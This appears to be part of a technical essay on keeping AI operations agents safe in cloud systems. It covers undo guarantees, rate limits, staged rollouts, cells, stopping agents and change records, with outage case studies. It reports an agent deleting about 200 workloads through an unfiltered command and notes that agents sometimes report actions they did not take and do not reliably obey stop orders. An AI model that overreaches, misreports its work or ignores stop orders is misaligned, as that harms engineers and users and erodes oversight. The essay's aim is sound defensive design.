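|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

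On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of repaired failures from three to nine. Without it, each new attempt started from whatever damage the last one had left. On ITBench, undo made no difference, mainly because Stratus could clear eight of the problems by restarting programs. These scores measure whether the agent repaired the fault, not whether the guarantee about severity held during the repair.

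### A cache restart that passes the check

Suppose Stratus manages the web shop from the earlier example. The shop receives 2,400 requests a second, its cache answers 90% of them, and its database can answer 300 a second. One alert reports old prices, so if every weight is 1, severity is 1.

Stratus might reject a flush command because it can't undo it. But it can delete a pod, since Kubernetes can create the pod again, and the paper's illustration of the undo mechanism includes such a deletion. If the cache keeps its data in memory, deleting its pods also empties it. Assume that the application waits ten seconds for the database, and that an alert goes off once errors have lasted a minute:

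| Time after the deletion | State of the shop | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | Old prices, no errors | 1 |
| 5 seconds | New pods running, about 10,000 reads waiting | 0 |
| 11 seconds | First reads time out | 0 |
| 72 seconds | Most reads fail, two alerts and one violated agreement | 3 |

Stratus measures severity after five seconds. The price alert has cleared, every pod is running and no request has failed yet, so Stratus commits the change as an improvement. But the queue already holds more than half a minute of work, and only about 3,400 reads will return in time to refill the cache. If the hit rate is still below 87.5% after those reads, the database can't catch up and the shop fails.

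All three stated assumptions hold in this trace. One agent made a short series of changes, and Stratus never needed to undo them. The proof fails here because it also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it. It treats the state after a read-only command as identical to the state before it, but here the queue grew while no agent was changing anything.

A cloud outage on September 29, 2026 had an even longer delay. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a planned update in Sweden began clearing an internal service's caches at 09:38 UTC, during the region's busiest hours. Two faults in how the service read its caches sent most lookups to the system behind the caches. By about 10:00, that system was receiving 20 times its normal traffic. Customers were affected from 10:03, and monitoring raised an alert at 10:17. A severity check in the first 20 minutes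 would probably have passed.

That outage lasted until 15:58, mainly because of another safeguard. Each server's health check tested whether the server could connect to the database. Servers that had run out of network connections failed the test and restarted, which left fewer servers to handle the load. Service recovered after engineers removed the database test from the health check.

### An undo that empties the cache again

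Now suppose Stratus gives the shop's cache more memory. Changing this setting usually makes Kubernetes replace the running pods, which empties the cache. This time Stratus waits two minutes before measuring severity. By then the hit rate has recovered to only 50%, so the database is receiving 1,200 reads a second, and about 108,000 reads are waiting. Severity has risen from 1 to 3, so Stratus restores the old memory setting.

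The settings are now as they were, but the queue still holds six minutes of work. The undo also replaced the pods a second time, which discarded everything the cache had reloaded. All 2,400 reads a second now go to the database, and the queue is growing more than twice as fast as it was before the undo.

The assumption that undo restores the earlier state exactly fails here. Stratus saved the settings but not the cached results or the queue, which also affect severity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or outside systems. Stratus can retry up to nine times, and if it treats the shop as restored, each attempt starts from a worse state than the one it recorded.

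*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that saves more. It records an agent's files and the memory of its running programs, so it can restore a program's cached data if the program runs in the agent's own sandbox. For outside services, it relies on compensating actions, such as writing old values back to a database, and rejects requests that it can't undo this way. It also assumes that nobody else affects the part of the service that the agent uses, but in a live shop thousands of customers do so every second.

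### What a longer wait would cost

Waiting longer before committing would catch the first failure. In the shop, 75 seconds would be enough. In Microsoft's outage, a check based on alerts would have had to wait about 40 minutes. If Stratus waited that long after every attempt, a repair with one attempt and nine retries would take 6 hours and 40 minutes longer. Stratus needed retries in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, so the wait would often be repeated. If Stratus held its lock while it waited, none of its other agents could make repairs.

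A bad change also harms users for as long as it stays in place. If a change makes 30% of the shop's requests fail, waiting 40 minutes before undoing it causes about 1.7 million failed requests. Stratus could avoid most of this by undoing the change as soon as severity rises, and waiting only when the score looks good. But some useful repairs make things worse for a while, as when the agent moves programs off a machine, and an immediate undo would stop them too. A longer wait also gives unrelated events more time to affect the score, so Stratus may undo a good repair because evening traffic caused an alert.

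Better measurements could shorten the wait. In the shop example, the queue was growing within a second and the database was fully busy, so a score that included queue length and cache hit rate would have risen at the five-second check. Someone would have to choose the measurements and weights for each service, and a bad choice could hide harm. For example, if every weight is 1, a change that clears three minor alerts but violates one service agreement lowers severity from 3 to 1.

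Undo can't clear a queue or refill a cache, so it helps to keep each change small in the first place.

### Limits on the number and pace of changes

A limit in the system itself applies no matter why an agent wants to act. These three limits use the services from earlier examples:

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| One of twelve servers out of service at a time | Two agents restart servers at 88% utilisation and push the rest to 106% | Restarting all twelve takes 72 minutes if each needs six minutes to restart and warm up |
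| 20 backfill workers instead of 200 | A database at 95% rises to 108% instead of 96% | A backfill of 100,000 records takes seven hours instead of 42 minutes |
| 2% of a cache's entries cleared per minute | A full flush overloads the database | A permission that someone has withdrawn may stay in the cache for 50 minutes |

The limit on servers prevents a loss of capacity, and the other two prevent sudden load. But the owner has to set each limit for the busiest hour. At 95% utilisation, restarting even one server would overload the others. Restarting servers one at a time may also fail to end a retry storm, because each restarted server receives the same flood of requests.

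*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic that led to a limit of this kind. An agent was cleaning up unused workloads on a shared cluster. One step in its command returned nothing, so the command ran without a filter and matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, which affected about 20 engineers.

Another team then limited deletions to a fixed number per hour for each type of resource and each section of the cluster. Malhotra estimates that such a limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. The same method could limit restarts or traffic moves. Agents need no approval within the limit, and the allowance renews itself, so routine work can continue. But if an allowance of 20 resets on the hour, an agent can make 20 changes at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00.

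Cloudflare had a similar failure in conventional software. On February 20, 2026, a clean-up task requested the customer address ranges due for removal but left a value blank, so the receiving program returned every range. The task withdrew about 1,100 ranges in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Restoring them all took more than four further hours, because the task had also removed some customers' settings. Cloudflare had written the task to replace a risky manual process. Cloudflare now plans an automatic stop for changes that are too fast or too broad.

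A limit on each agent is too weak, because ten agents that may each restart two servers can together restart twenty. The limit has to apply to the whole group of servers and count everyone's changes. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a similar approach at Google. To take a cluster out of service, an agent has to send its request through a separate control system, which checks for spare capacity and applies global limits. These rules apply to people as well as agents.

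Urgent repairs sometimes need an exception. At Anthropic, people can override the deletion limit, but not from inside an agent's session. Overrides by people can also be dangerous. On October 9, 2025, engineers doing a manual clean-up bypassed Microsoft's protection system, which had correctly blocked faulty settings for Azure Front Door. Tiwari and colleagues report that this disrupted service mainly in Europe and Africa.

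Limits on automatic failover involve the same trade-off. The limit that AWS planned after its October 2025 outage would prevent faulty health checks from removing most of a healthy service. But if a zone has really failed, the limit would also delay the removal of dead servers, and some users would keep reaching them in the meantime.

### Staged rollout and automatic halt

In a staged rollout, a change reaches a small part of the system first, and software halts or reverses it if errors increase. This can keep a fault from reaching every server at once. Cloudflare lacked this protection for some settings in late 2025. According to InfoQ (2026), settings that spread almost instantly around the world led to an outage of over two hours in November and another in December that affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases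 such settings gradually and reverses them automatically.

Staging fails when harm takes longer to appear than each stage lasts. The faulty Azure Front Door settings of October 29, 2025 passed every stage because the crashes came later. Since they had passed, the rollout system also saved them as the "last known good" version, the copy it would use for an automatic reversal. The main program on each server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of settings, which took about four and a half hours. Tiwari and colleagues say engineers can now return to any earlier version.

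Microsoft also added rollout stages and lengthened the wait between them. Customers' changes then took about 45 minutes to reach all sites, up from five to ten. The delay could harm customers who needed to block an attack or move traffic away from a failing data centre. To shorten it, Microsoft planned to have a separate process on each server load new settings before the programs serving users did. If the settings crashed that process, users would not be affected.

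The order of stages matters too. On September 30, 2026, Microsoft was updating network gateways that work in pairs. Its software marked a restarted gateway as healthy before it had recovered its routing settings, then updated the other one. Some customers lost their connections because neither gateway was ready. After about 30 minutes of failed requests for settings, the gateways fell back on their own stored copies. A stored copy lets a server keep working without the control plane, but it may be out of date.

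### Isolated cells

A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles only some of the customers. If a service has ten equal cells and an agent can change only one, a bad cache flush affects about a tenth of the customers. Cells also contain cascading failures, because a retry storm in one cell can't add load to another unless the two share a component or one sends traffic to the other.

Cloudflare divides the system that runs customers' programs into parts and releases changes first to one that serves only free customers, so they bear more of the risk. Cloudflare says a faulty change should now affect only a small percentage of those customers before the system reverses it.

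The drawback is that cells can't easily share spare capacity. Suppose a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second receives 700, and one customer sends 40 more. Utilisation rises from 70% to 74%. If the service is instead split into ten cells that can each handle 100 and receive 70, the customer's cell rises from 70% to 110% while the other nine have room. Moving the excess to another cell would relieve the overloaded one, but would also recreate a path for overload to spread.

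Dividing a service into cells gives little protection if one agent can change them all. An agent that responds to an alert by restarting the cache in every cell does as much damage as it would in an undivided service. Owners can prevent this by giving each agent permission to change only one cell at a time.

### Reserved capacity and load shedding

Overload often cuts operators off from the controls they need, as it did at CenturyLink and OpenAI. Reserved capacity keeps part of a system free for repairs. If the shop's database sets aside 15 of its 300 queries a second for operators, they can still run commands when users fill the rest. At a cache hit rate of 90%, this reserve lowers the number of requests the shop can serve from 3,000 a second to 2,850. Agents need a separate allowance, or their diagnostic queries could fill the reserve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reserving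 capacity for recovery work as well, so that it doesn't compete with new requests.

Load shedding interrupts the feedback loop. In the example from Huang and colleagues, operators have to refuse more than 200 of the usual 700 requests a second to be sure of recovery, and they need a retry budget or similar limit to stop the refused clients from returning at once. They also need to know which requests to refuse, because refusing health checks may cause a load balancer to remove working servers, and refusing the reads that would refill a cache prolongs the overload.

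During the October 2025 outage, AWS slowed background jobs in its Lambda service so that requests from waiting users could go first. In Microsoft's September 30 outage, a surge of requests from restarting gateways overwhelmed the regional control plane, and the existing limits were too weak to protect its most important work.

### Letting work return slowly

When a service recovers, all the work that people or programs have postponed can arrive together and overload it again. Operators can prevent this by admitting the backlog at a fixed rate:

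time to clear the backlog = waiting jobs ÷ jobs admitted per second

Suppose operators pause a company's agents for an hour and 36,000 jobs pile up. The service can complete 100 jobs a second and receives 80 new ones a second. If operators admit 20 waiting jobs a second, the backlog clears in half an hour, but the service runs at full capacity and even a small burst overloads it. If they admit 10 a second, the backlog takes an hour to clear, but a tenth of the capacity stays free.

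This caution keeps some users waiting after the original fault is fixed. In October 2025, AWS had repaired its server manager by 5:28 a.m. but did not start relaxing its limits on new servers until 11:23 a.m., and finished at 1:50 p.m. During that time, customers received errors for requests that AWS might otherwise have accepted. Other systems were still working through their backlogs, and lifting the limits sooner might have overloaded them.

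Microsoft also returned traffic gradually after the October 29 failure of Azure Front Door, and blocked all changes to settings in the meantime. According to a Microsoft statement quoted by The Stack, the outage had worsened because traffic became unevenly distributed as failing servers dropped out.

### Stopping the agents

In an incident that involves agents, people first need to stop the agents from making further changes. Telling them to stop is unreliable. Malhotra says that a single sentence of written guidance works about 80% of the time. If an order to stop worked equally well and each agent responded independently, the chance of 20 agents all obeying would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At Anthropic, agents reach other systems through a proxy, a program that holds the real credentials and forwards their calls. Blocking calls at the proxy would stop new changes whether or not the agents cooperated.

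The block should allow reads, so that agents can still help with the diagnosis. It also has to stop commands that are already on their way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a method for this called epoch fencing. Each time control passes to someone new, the system increases a number, and it rejects any change that carries an older number. This also stops changes from agents that don't yet know about the handover.

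Stopping new commands doesn't stop work that earlier ones started. A backfill keeps running until someone cancels it, and client libraries may keep retrying. When Microsoft paused its gateway updates on September 30, customers had trouble for another four and a half hours. An earlier change had made each request to the control plane take longer, and the outage ended only after engineers also reversed that change.

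A pause can also leave work half finished. If an agent has taken three servers out of service to restart them, pausing it leaves them offline until someone brings them back. If an agent is limiting traffic to protect a database, the pause must leave that limit in place. Operators therefore need a list of what each agent was doing when they paused it.

Ending the pause is also risky. Microsoft's September 30 outage began when a temporary restriction on updates expired and many updates that should have gone out in stages resumed within a short period. Agents that restart together with an hour of postponed tasks could cause the same kind of surge, so people should restart them in small groups instead of letting the pause expire on a timer.

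### Emergency access and a record of changes

Engineers can't use a stop switch if the outage has cut them off from it. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a failure of its network could lock out the people repairing it. Only a few staff had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and on April 7, 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 staff. Emergency access also gives attackers another way in and may bypass the usual limits, so an agent should never hold it.

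People also need to know what the agents changed. Anthropic's proxy marks each call with the identity of the agent and its session, and Kubernetes copies that identity to any further jobs the agent starts. Malhotra points out that if agents could choose their own names, an agent that had used up its allowance could get another allowance by renaming itself. Google also requires agents to log their reasons for each action, which can help an engineer understand a failed repair. But agents sometimes report things they did not do, so the list of changes should come from the systems that made them.

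The record has to cover neighbouring services as well as the failing one. In Microsoft's outage in Sweden, engineers reviewed recent updates to the affected AI service at 11:21, but the update that had cleared the caches belonged to a different internal service. They did not connect it to the extra traffic until 16:30, half an hour after customers' service had recovered.

A record can also reveal harm that no single entry shows. Anthropic counts how many investigations one of its agents opens each hour into failed software tests. One morning the number rose far above normal, which alerted an engineer. Each investigation looked reasonable on its own, but dozens concerned the same infrastructure fault. The team then told the agent to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations.
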